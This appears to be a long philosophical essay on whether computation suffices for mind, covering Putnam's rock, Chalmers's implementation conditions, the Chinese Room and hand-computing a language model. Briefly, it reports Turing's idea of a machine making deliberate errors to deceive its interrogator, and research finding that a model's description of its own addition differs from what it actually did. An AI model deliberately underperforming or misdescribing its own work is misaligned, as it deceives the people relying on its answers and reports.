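This argument differs from Searle's Chinese Room argument, which assumes that a computer handles symbols. This argument also doesn't show that digital computers lack minds, since one might have a mind for another reason, such as its materials.

Searle makes an exception for Turing's human computer. A clerk consciously follows the rules, so the rules explain what the clerk writes, whereas a digital computer only behaves as if it were following them. On this view, if Turing machines are models of human clerks, they describe the one kind of computing that needs no outside interpreter.

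The premise that computing needs an interpreter is much more open to objection than the premise that minds don't depend on one. Someone could still reject the premise about minds. Daniel Dennett, for instance, treats attributing beliefs to something as a useful way of predicting what it will do. But a person with toothache is in pain whether or not anyone else finds it useful to say so, and if every mind depended on an interpreter, interpreters would need interpreters too.

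### Putnam's proof

By 1988 Putnam had turned against computationalism, and in *Representation and Reality* he tried to prove something close to Searle's claim about the wall. David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and criticises it in detail. It concerns finite automata, which have finitely many states and a machine table but no tape. These ones also have no input or output, so each state simply leads to the next. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. He claimed that any ordinary object exposed to its surroundings, such as a rock, implements this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07:

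1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from some natural clock in its surroundings always makes a slight difference.
2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the collection of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second, and so on to s7. By step 1, these collections do not overlap.
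3. Define a new physical state, a, as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and another, b, as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. The rock now goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. Pair a with A and b with B, and it has followed the table.

The method works for any automaton of this kind, because one can first work out the automaton's sequence of states and then define the rock's states to match. If implementing some automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would implement that one too, and computationalists would have to accept that rocks have minds. The proof would also support Searle's view, because if every object carried out every computation, only an interpreter could pick out one as *the* computation that a particular object performs.

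Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that an object that gives the right outputs implements every automaton with the same relation between inputs and outputs. Chalmers shows how strange this is with an example of two machines. One prints 0 whatever number it receives. The other tests whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also implements the second. Computationalists could then no longer say that what happens inside a system matters to whether it has a mind. Their view would reduce to behaviourism, on which having a mind consists only in being disposed to behave in certain ways.

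### What the rock would have done

A machine table also specifies what the machine would do in situations that never arise. The paper machine that Saha and colleagues built to test for divisibility by three passes through states A, B, C, B and A when it reads 1001. Putnam's method can pair those five states with five minutes in the life of a rock. But if the third digit had been 1 instead of 0, the machine would have stayed in C and ended with a remainder of 2, while the rock would have done the same thing as before. The mapping therefore captures one run of the machine and leaves out the rest of its table.

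Chalmers therefore requires an object to match every rule in the table. Whenever the object is in a state that corresponds to C, however it got there, it must move to one that corresponds to the state after C in the table. The transitions must also be reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, Putnam's rock might have entered a total state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that physics determines the rock's next state, but he also assumed that we know the outside conditions during the next minute, which the rock's present state doesn't determine.

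Chalmers then repaired the proof himself. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays at whatever setting it has. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states correspond to the states the automaton goes through from its first. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, dial setting 2 corresponds to a run that starts from one of them, and so on until every state is covered. Every rule of the automaton then matches a transition the object would make at some dial setting, even if the dial never leaves 1. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no input. Chalmers thinks many ordinary objects probably contain both, since marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

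He concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state can lead to only one other. A person would have acted differently in different circumstances, but these automata, like a wind-up toy, can follow only one course. Allowing inputs helps but is not enough, because an object with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. Attaching a recorder to a machine that always prints 0 would make it a tester of prime numbers.

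### Parts that work separately

Chalmers solves this problem by dividing each state of a computation into parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each overall state is a list of values, one for each part, much as each square of a tape holds a symbol. The rules specify how each part's next value depends on the present values of the parts. To implement such an automaton, an object needs a separate physical region for each part, and it has to respond as the rules require to every combination of values.

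This requirement is very demanding. Putnam's rock supplied a sequence of only seven states. An automaton with 100 parts, each either on or off, has 2^100 possible overall states, or about 10^30, and the object must be such that it would make the right transition from each of them.

Chalmers found one loophole in his definition. Every part could store a record of the earlier states of all the parts, and an interpreter could look up the right value in that record. But even with only three parts, each record would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original length, and the object would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers thought that even this impossible object shouldn't count, so he admitted that his definition needs another condition, perhaps that the same kind of mechanism underlies each transition. The definition is still good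 enough for real objects, and by that definition Searle's wall almost certainly isn't running WordStar.

Chalmers denies the premise that an object computes only relative to an interpreter. He argues that an object may carry out several computations at once, and that people can choose which one to talk about but not whether the object carries it out. If he is right, the argument from observer-dependence fails, but that alone doesn't establish computationalism. Chalmers calls his result "only half the story", and the harder half is to show that minds arise from the kind of causal organisation that a computation describes.

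Searle could answer that a pattern of causes is not a computation until someone gives it that role, but then the disagreement is largely about the word "computing". A computationalist can stop using the word and say that a mind depends on the pattern, which Searle admits a brain might contain. Searle also objects that a pattern explains nothing. He says that a word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody thinks this explains how typewriters work. This is a good objection to inferring a shared mechanism from shared behaviour. It is much weaker against Chalmers, whose account is an ordinary causal explanation in which each part of the object must change because of what the other parts are doing.

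Relying on what an object would have done raises a more serious problem. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) retreats to a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same run as an automaton executing a given program. Suppose that a digital computer feels pain while it runs some program. Before an identical run, an engineer disconnects a circuit that the run never uses. Every event in the run is the same as before, but the machine no longer implements the same automaton, so on a strict computationalist view its pain could disappear. Tim Maudlin used this kind of case to argue against computationalism in 1989, and Chalmers left his argument for separate treatment.

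It is hard to see how an unused, disconnected circuit could affect whether something hurts. But having an ability depends on what would have happened in other cases. Someone who can add would also have got other sums right, whereas a recording of one correct sum can't add. So this objection is much stronger against computationalism about experience than against computationalism about thinking.

### Computing as something people ascribe

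Schweizer defends the simple mapping account and accepts that computing depends on observers. He compares being a computer with being a table. Water is water because of what it is made of, but without human practices, nothing in a piece of wood makes it a table. People set the standard for tables, but there can still be a fact about whether something meets it.

Part of Schweizer's case concerns people who calculate on paper, such as someone who works out 2 + 1 by following a machine table and redrawing the whole tape after each step. This person is clearly computing, yet no drawing causes the next one. The natural reply is that the person causes the drawings and is part of the system. Schweizer answers that nobody can describe a person's choices as physical regularities that match the algorithm. But we don't need such a description to know that a careful person would have drawn something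 else if the symbols had been different, which is the kind of dependence Chalmers wants.

Schweizer next imagines that the person tosses a coin before each step and follows the rule only if it lands heads. It lands heads every time, and the person gets the right answer. Schweizer says that the person has still carried out the computation, which seems true of that run. But it would be odd to say that the person and the coin implement an adding machine, since they would probably fail at the next sum. Schweizer distinguishes performing one computation from implementing a whole machine, and thinks the latter is always a matter of degree because every real device has limited memory. This is correct, but properties that come in degrees, such as the strength of a bridge, needn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

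Schweizer distinguishes useful implementations from useless ones, rather than true from false. We use computers to find out things we don't know, but to match a rock to a computation, someone must already have worked out every step. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes the same point with a list of whole numbers. If we pair the first step of any computation with 1, the second with 2 and so on, the list "implements" that computation, but the pairing only numbers the steps.

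This difference seems to lie in the calculator and the rock themselves, not only in how useful they are, even if people's interests explain why anyone cares about it. A stranger who knows how to read a calculator's display can use it to add two numbers that its makers never thought about, but no set of labels fixed in advance would let the stranger do that with a rock.

Schweizer accepts that computing needs an interpreter and gives up computationalism, the claim that computing is enough for a mind. He keeps the weaker theory that computation is a good high-level description of how a brain works, which scientists can test against what they know about nerve cells and behaviour. If someone objects that a bucket of water fits the same abstract description, he thinks scientists can reply "Yes, and so what?" This weaker theory lets computational psychology withstand Putnam's and Searle's objections.

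### Computing as the function of a mechanism

On Gualtiero Piccinini's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a heart do. Biologists explain how the heart pumps blood by describing what each part contributes. A computer's function is to process states according to a rule that depends only on certain differences between them. The states can be voltages, gear positions or anything else, provided the mechanism can tell them apart and respond to them correctly. Rocks don't compute, because their parts have no functions, and hearts don't compute, because their function is to pump blood.

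An advantage of this account is that a faulty calculator counts as malfunctioning, not as correctly computing some other mathematical function. But Piccinini then needs something other than an interpreter to give devices their functions, or Kripke's question about what makes a fault a fault will come up again. Evolution might do this for brains. A calculator presumably gets its function from the people who make and use it.

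So Piccinini too denies that computing needs an interpreter, most convincingly in the case of brains. His account blocks the argument from observer-dependence but gives no reason to think that computing is enough for a mind. It is also hard to reconcile with that claim. If an exact copy of a thinking computer came together by chance, it would have no designer or evolutionary history, so perhaps its parts would have no functions and it wouldn't compute. A computationalist who accepted this would have to say that the original thinks and the copy doesn't.

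In 2024 Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed a test that does not appeal to functions. An object passes if we can learn no more about the course of the computation from its exact physical state than from its computational state. Putnam's rock fails. If the automaton is in state A, we can infer only that B comes next, but if the rock is in s5, we can also infer that this is the third A and that two intervals remain. A calculator passes if every exact voltage that counts as 1 has the same consequences for the rest of the calculation. The test is a good way to exclude the rock without consulting an interpreter. However, both groupings of the three-level gates seem to pass, so it doesn't settle whether that device is adding.

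### Whether computing requires meaning

Shagrir thinks that what a device computes depends, at least in part, on what its states represent. He argues that a device can implement several automata at once, and that which one we count as its computation can change with the device's task, so something other than implementation must determine which one counts.

Suppose a three-level device sorts fruit. Its low and medium outputs both represent apples and its high output represents oranges, so low and medium belong together. If someone moves the device to a setting where medium and high both represent oranges, medium belongs with high instead. The device now performs a different computation, although its wiring is the same.

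Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoid this conclusion by identifying the device's computation with its behaviour at all three levels, so there is no need to choose a grouping. Shagrir objects that, on this view, two sensors could do the same task by the same method and still count as different computers because one has an extra voltage level that makes no difference to the task. This is a fair point about how scientists classify devices, but it doesn't show that the patterns in the voltages depend on meaning, and Shagrir agrees that they don't. He holds that implementation itself doesn't involve representation, and notes that a computationalist could still say that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind.

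Schweizer would object that symbols get their meanings from people, so if computing requires meaning, it depends on interpreters. That may be true of the symbols in a spreadsheet. But if brain states represent things because of how they connect with the body and the world, the brain can compute without an outside interpreter. Shagrir can therefore deny the premise about interpreters too, but his view is a problem for the many computationalists who hoped computing would explain how a physical system comes to have thoughts *about* anything. If computing already requires states that represent something, it can't be the whole explanation.

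### The mapmaker and present AI systems

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind applied the argument from observer-dependence to current AI. He was not speaking for his employer, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Lerchner argues that physical changes become computation only when a conscious "mapmaker" divides them into symbols. He accepts that the voltages in a chip settle into stable ranges without anyone's help. But he thinks that only someone who already has concepts can treat everything in a range as the same symbol, and that concepts come from experience. He concludes that consciousness has to exist before computation does, so computation can't produce it.

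Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series represents a Beethoven melody under one key for interpreting the voltages, and the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices under others. He applies the same reasoning to language models of any size, since the numbers inside them are symbols from a finite list. Giving a model cameras and robotic arms doesn't change this, in his view, because the sensors only supply it with more numbers. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program.

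Lerchner is right that people had to be conscious before they could invent binary notation and design chips. But people also needed concepts to describe digestion, which went on before anyone had them. To reach his conclusion, he has to show that computation, unlike digestion, is only a description. The melody example shows only that one series of states can represent many things. Chalmers could accept that, because the states cause one another in the same way however we interpret them.

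The grouping of voltages also exists in the circuit, not only in someone's mind. Lerchner says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation, because a mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages alike. But the circuit's next component responds to both in the same way. Engineers designed it to do so, and it still does when nobody is thinking about it.

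Lerchner also argues that only the chip's physical properties have effects. He says that if running a program produced experience, the chip's material would have to make it capable of consciousness, whatever program it ran. But loading a different program changes the chip's physical state, and so which events in it cause which others. If consciousness depends on physical organisation, as Lerchner thinks, the program could matter because it is part of that organisation.

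*Computation Enables Action* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, takes a more modest position than many defenders of machine consciousness. It doesn't claim there is evidence that any AI system is conscious yet, but it calls it absurd to say that a conscious AI is impossible, because there is nothing magical about biological brains. That reason doesn't answer Lerchner, who agrees that consciousness need not be biological. But the reply is right that a lack of evidence for consciousness in today's systems doesn't prove that no computer can be conscious.

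Other doubts about AI consciousness don't involve interpreters. Lerchner cites 2025 work by Anil Seth and Ned Block, who argue that consciousness may depend on the processes that keep organisms alive. If they are right, a language model could compute in the fullest sense and still experience nothing. Unlike Lerchner's argument, theirs depends on evidence about living things, so biologists could discover that it is wrong.

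Present AI systems differ in two ways from a wall or a bucket of water, which can be said to compute only because someone has found a clever way to describe it. A data centre running a language model would have carried out a different calculation if the user had asked a different question, and it produces English sentences that people can read without first working out what the answer ought to be. These systems easily meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing some very complex computation, but this does not settle whether that computation, or any other, is enough for thought.

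## Whether a system that only follows rules can think

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains digital computers by comparing them with human computers, people who calculate by hand. A human computer follows fixed rules from a book, may not depart from them, and has as much paper as needed. In a digital computer, a store replaces the paper and the book, an "executive unit" carries out the individual operations, and a control makes sure they happen in the right order. Turing wrote that such machines are intended to do anything a human computer could do, and he asked whether they can think. The comparison makes the question harder, because a human computer's job is to obey the rules without using judgement.

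### The imitation game

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because he said that answering it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would turn it into an opinion poll. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

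The questions can be about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing didn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose the imitation game, which means that losing would prove little. People disagree about whether winning would prove more. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if only the machine itself could know that it thinks, then by the same standard nobody can know that other people think.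 He said that people avoid arguing about this by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking the machine whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet. The machine answers that it would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Teachers use questions like this to find out whether a pupil has understood something or only memorised it.

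This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. But we have more evidence about other people than their conversation, since they have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did.

### Whether Turing thought that thinking is computing

Both supporters and critics of computationalism often attribute it to Turing. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) argues that Turing held a quite different view. Proudfoot points out that the imitation game measures the interrogator's reaction, although most readers take it to be either a test of the machine's behaviour or a way to gather evidence about its inner workings. A test of behaviour alone could consist of a series of tasks, without any deception or human rival. Turing wasn't using the game to study the machine's inner workings either, since he agreed in a 1952 radio discussion that the judges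 may not look at the machine's method.

Turing's 1948 report contains an earlier version of the game, under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". A poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move from written rules, and may find it hard to tell which opponent it is. Turing had tried something similar himself. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that we are little tempted to call it intelligent if we can explain and predict what it does. In 1952 he added that anyone who can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain regards the process as "unimaginative donkey-work".

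Proudfoot concludes that Turing treated intelligence as some philosophers treat colour. On their theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, a machine thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes a machine that finds its replies in a table of every possible conversation, because such a table would be too large to exist. On this reading, computation alone is not enough for thinking, because thinking also depends on how people respond to the machine.

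Proudfoot makes a strong case that Turing was not a computationalist. It is less clear that Turing held the other theory, that people's opinion makes a thing intelligent. His remarks in 1948 and 1952 describe what people *regard* as intelligent, which doesn't commit him to that theory. In 1950 he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which suggests that he didn't want to offer any theory of thinking. The theory about people's opinion is also odd. If a scientist could explain everything in a woman's brain, the scientist might stop being impressed by her intelligence, but she would think as well as before.

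### Mental states as lines in a machine table

The best-known positive argument that the right program would be enough for a mind came from Hilary Putnam's functionalism of the 1960s, which defines a mental state by its causal role. Block, in *What is functionalism*, illustrates this with a machine that tells whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s:

| State | On receiving a 1 | Next state |
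|---|---|---|
| S1 | answer "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | answer "Even" | S1 |

S1 is the state in which a 1 makes the machine answer "Odd" and enter another state, where a further 1 makes it answer "Even" and return to S1. The table specifies nothing else about S1, so a set of gears, an electronic circuit or a clerk with a note could be in that state.

Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that, in the simplest version of functionalism, mental states are the states of a Turing machine. In 1936, Turing had used a person's states of mind to justify giving his machine internal states. Functionalists instead used the machine's states to explain states of mind.

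Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, applied this to pain. He replaced the tape with signals from the senses and movements of the body, and let the table give probabilities for what happens next. On his account, a creature that can feel pain needs a way of ranking outcomes, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. It is in pain when it receives certain signals from those sensors, which it ranks very low.

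Putnam presented this as an empirical hypothesis and compared it with the rival view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. On the rival view, a mammal in pain and an octopus in pain must share some physical and chemical state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same must be true of hunger and every other mental state, so a single exception would refute the view. Putnam thought an exception overwhelmingly likely. He added that we recognise hunger by what a hungry animal does, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry.

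This is a good argument against identifying pain with one chemical state, but it doesn't show that anything with the right table feels pain. Mammals and octopuses both have living nerve cells, and life may be part of what matters. Putnam himself added a condition unrelated to the table: a creature in pain can't be made of parts that can feel pain themselves. He wanted to rule out a swarm of bees feeling pain as a single creature. A group of people following the table together would fail this condition even though a network of switches doing the same work would pass, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only organisation matters.

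### The Chinese Room

Searle used the human computer to attack the claim that the right program would be enough for thinking. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) focuses on a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program uses stored information about what usually happens in restaurants to answer "no", although the story doesn't mention it. Some researchers thought that such programs literally understand stories, a view Searle called "strong AI".

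Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, and identify them only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives contain information about restaurants, a story and some questions, and those he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. People also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. He understands everything in English and nothing in Chinese, although with the Chinese symbols he does everything that the computer does. The argument is short:

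1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. A person can run any program by following its rules, and still understand no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The second step depends on reading Turing machines as models of a person calculating, because it assumes that someone with enough time and paper can do by hand whatever a digital computer does. Searle could therefore direct his argument at every possible program, including ones far more advanced than Schank's. Turing had described a similar arrangement for playing chess in 1948, which he called a paper machine.

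### Who or what would understand

Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man in the room is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. They argued that the system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. This *systems reply* denies the first step of the argument, on the grounds that the understanding need not belong to whoever carries out the rules.

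Yee's *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing* supports part of the reply with the theory of universal machines. When a universal Turing machine runs a program, two computations take place. The machine looks up and follows rules, and by doing so it carries out the computation the program describes. Someone who studied only the rule-following would find the same activity whether the program added numbers or played chess. The man in the room corresponds to the universal machine, so his account of what he is doing may reveal little about the program.

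*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers, so the rulebook can't list all the answers. Even for numbers below a million, there are a trillion possible sums. The book must contain a method, perhaps the 200 or so rules for adding columns of digits. If someone outside asks in Chinese for 7,823 + 4,567, Searle will follow those rules and hand out the symbols for 12,390. A correct addition has then taken place in the room, even though Searle doesn't know that the question was about numbers.

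Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't either, because it is only a part of him.

That inference is weak, because part of a person can have an ability that the whole person lacks in the ordinary sense. Imagine a woman who memorises the rules of a paper chess machine as meaningless instructions about letters and numbers. She can't explain a single move and doesn't know that she is playing chess, yet a good chess program is running in her head. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny demon that runs about in a Chinese speaker's brain, passing signals between the nerve cells exactly as the brain's chemicals did.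 The speaker still understands Chinese, and it would be a mistake to look for that understanding in the demon.

Searle's better objection is that supporters of the systems reply give no reason to think that the system understands, apart from its good answers. The dispute is over whether good answers are enough. Yee, who is sympathetic to the reply, accepts that the theory of computation shows only that there is a second computation in the room. A further argument is needed to show that this computation amounts to understanding.

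Searle also objected that the reply would apply to stomachs, since one can describe digestion as information processing too. This is a good argument against the claim that everything that processes information understands something. But a stomach doesn't give sensible answers to questions in Chinese, and it wouldn't meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing the program in the room.

Loginov and colleagues raise another objection to the thought experiment. An examiner could put a can of Coca-Cola in front of Searle and ask in Chinese what he can see, or how long they have been talking. No fixed book of rules about symbols contains the answers. With a camera and a clock, the room could answer, but then Searle might notice which symbols arrive when the can is there and begin to learn some Chinese. So either the room fails an unrestricted test or Searle comes to understand some Chinese.

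The point about the camera and the clock is good, because ordinary conversation does depend on facts outside any rulebook. The point about learning is less damaging. If Searle picked up a few words, it would be because he was observant, not because of the program. One could also divide the work among so many people that none of them saw enough to learn anything.

### Understanding from steps that need none

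The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew the opposite lesson from the human computer. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he writes that before Turing, people assumed human computers had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that their tasks could be reduced to mechanical actions that required no understanding. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension" and compares it with Darwin's discovery that natural selection can produce complex organisms without understanding anything.

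Dennett's next claim opposes Searle. A 2013 blog post, *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, quotes him as saying we can build "layer upon layer" of more sophisticated computation on Turing's simple steps until intelligence gradually returns. In a talk published by Big Think, he adds that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not their source.

Rules for single columns of digits are enough for addition, and repeated addition gives multiplication. Multiplication and subtraction can be used to find remainders, and remainders can be used to test whether a number is prime. Each of these layers has an ability that no single step below it has. A system with more layers might explain why its method works, notice when someone else has misapplied it, and choose a better one for an unusual case. On Dennett's view, a system that could do enough of this would understand arithmetic, with no further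 ingredient needed.

The blog post accuses Dennett of performing conjuring tricks. His argument does have a gap, because the word "gradually" doesn't explain how the later layers come to include understanding as well as skill. But he does refute the argument that a system can't understand because none of its steps does. A Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese even though none of its nerve cells does. Searle agreed that we are machines that think. He thought that brains understand because of their particular biological powers, whereas Dennett thought it was because of how their abilities fit together. The Chinese Room doesn't settle this disagreement, since Searle wouldn't find any understanding by operating one small part of a Chinese speaker's brain either.

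### A storm, a sum and a proof

The physics of brains probably allows a digital computer to simulate a whole brain, but Searle denied that the simulation would think. He argued that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, and that simulating the chemistry of a cow's udder produces no milk. He also imagined a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each connection between nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain. In Searle's view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

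Simulating a process sometimes reproduces it, though Searle was right that it doesn't always. If a computer simulates a clerk adding 47 and 38, it gets 85, which is as good a total as the clerk's. If it simulates a mathematician writing a proof in Lean, and the kernel accepts the proof, the result is a real proof, as valid as any other.

The difference depends on what the process has to produce. A storm has to produce water, and a computer simulating one produces only numbers that describe water. A sum or a proof consists of correctly arranged symbols, which a computer can produce. Some processes also need the right connections to their surroundings. A program that simulates a thermostat on a laptop heats nothing, but once connected to a thermometer and a boiler, it controls the temperature of the room. Much of what brains do, such as keeping the body upright and guiding the hand to a cup,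 is control of this sort.

A computer that simulates a storm produces no rain, but one that simulates addition really does add. Working out a conclusion from evidence seems more like addition, since whether the conclusion follows doesn't depend on what reached it. Searle would answer that a computer which prints "4" after "2 plus 2 equals" has given the right answer without knowing that "4" means four. This is a fair distinction, but we still need to know what it takes to understand what "4" means. If it takes only using "4" correctly in counting, measuring and explaining, a program with suitable connections could do it. If it requires a conscious grasp of the number, we would first have to know whether a computation can be conscious.

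Searle compared the way brains produce understanding to the way udders produce milk. The comparison assumes what he needs to prove. People can tell that a simulated udder has failed because there is no milk to collect and weigh, but nobody has found a substance that brains make when they understand something and that a simulation lacks. He may still be right that the brain's chemistry matters, but the examples of milk and storms don't show it.

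### Working a language model by hand

Language models can now hold the kind of conversation that Searle imagined, and a person could in principle do their calculations with pencil and paper. A language model divides text into fragments (words or parts of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. It combines these with a vast number of other numbers, called parameters, to compute a score for every fragment that could come next. The program uses the scores to pick a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats.

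Most of the work is multiplying and adding. For example, a small part of a model might receive the numbers 2 and 3 and have the parameters 0.5 and −1. It calculates 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2 and passes the result on. Each parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each fragment needs about

2 × 100,000,000,000 = 200,000,000,000 operations.

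A year has about 31,600,000 seconds. Someone who did one operation a second, day and night, would need

200,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 6,300 years

for one fragment, and over 300,000 years for a reply of fifty. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each fragment, which shortens the work but doesn't change its nature.

A crowd would be faster. Loginov and colleagues describe a story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, published before Searle's paper, in which thousands of mathematicians act as the parts of a computer. They translate a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them understands it or knows what the work is for. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the arithmetic for one fragment equally, each would do 25 operations, but passing the results around would take extra time.

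Searle's argument concerns what is possible in principle, so the slowness of a single worker doesn't answer it. But that slowness is a reason to be careful with the picture of a man and a rulebook. It seems obvious that nothing in such a room understands Chinese, partly because we imagine a simple book and a few minutes of work. We are poor at imagining what a process with 200 billion steps per fragment could amount to, just as we would be if we tried to picture a brain one nerve cell at a time.

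### Rules that nobody wrote

Programmers wrote the rules for conversation in the Chinese Room, but nobody writes such rules for a language model. Engineers write the instructions for multiplying and adding, and another program adjusts the parameters during training, mostly to make the model better at predicting text. A model may reply tactfully to bad news even though its program contains no instruction to do so.

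Turing estimated that sixty programmers could perhaps write a program for the imitation game in fifty years, but he suggested teaching a simpler "child machine" instead. Its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. He considered the objection that a machine can't learn because its rules are supposed to describe everything it ever does, and learning would change them. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules. Similarly, training a language model changes its parameters but not the instructions for arithmetic.

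Turing also distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. "Stop at a red light" is a rule of conduct, which a driver can know and decide to follow. "If you pinch a person, they squeak" is a law of behaviour, which holds whether or not the person has heard of it. He used this distinction to criticise the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. Even if no set of rules of conduct is complete, there could still be a complete set of laws that describes how a person behaves.

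The same distinction applies to the phrase "only follows rules". A person who computes a language model's output by hand follows its arithmetic as rules of conduct. The model doesn't consult that arithmetic when it answers a question, just as a driver doesn't consult the chemistry of nerve cells at a red light. A language model has no written rules for conversation, so we can't argue that it is unable to think because it merely obeys them.

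This doesn't refute Searle, who allowed the room to run any program. If anything, the arithmetic supports the Chinese Room argument better than the original rules did, because the worker sees only long lists of numbers, never a Chinese character, and so can't learn which symbols go with a can of Coca-Cola. Learned parameters support Dennett's side more indirectly, because training could have produced layers of ability that nobody planned, though research would have to establish whether it has.

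### What researchers find inside

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a pattern of activity associated with Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced this pattern with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used an intermediate step that a person might also use, rather than relying only on a stored association of "Austin" with "Dallas" and "capital".

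The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimates the rough size of the total while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as schoolbooks teach. Its explanation seems to come from what people have written about addition rather than from any knowledge of its own steps. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence about what a model has done. This doesn't show that the model understands nothing, since people also give wrong accounts of how they reached a conclusion. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the questions they tried.

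These findings count against the strongest sceptical descriptions of language models. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) describes them as capturing statistical relations among fragments of text, with no access to anything the text is about. But researchers can identify a pattern for Texas that leads to Austin, and can replace it with the pattern for California. This is more organised than the word "statistical" suggests. Searle could still object that it was the researchers who associated the pattern with Texas, and that the model has only one pattern leading to another.

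*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided about whether such models understand. It explains the objection with a comparison from Stevan Harnad. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from symbol to symbol and never reach a meaning. The comparison is persuasive about a dictionary, but a model's training text also includes descriptions of how people use words to do things, and some models now work with images or control other software. It is hard to say how much connection to the world a meaning needs, since people who have never been to Texas can still understand a good deal about it.

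### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Much of the argument about thinking machines treats three questions with different answers as one. The question of intelligence is the easiest, because we usually judge intelligence by what someone can do. A system that found a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had sought for 47 years, is highly intelligent at mathematics by any ordinary standard. Someone who refuses to call it intelligent because it "only" did arithmetic on parameters is making a claim about something other than its abilities.

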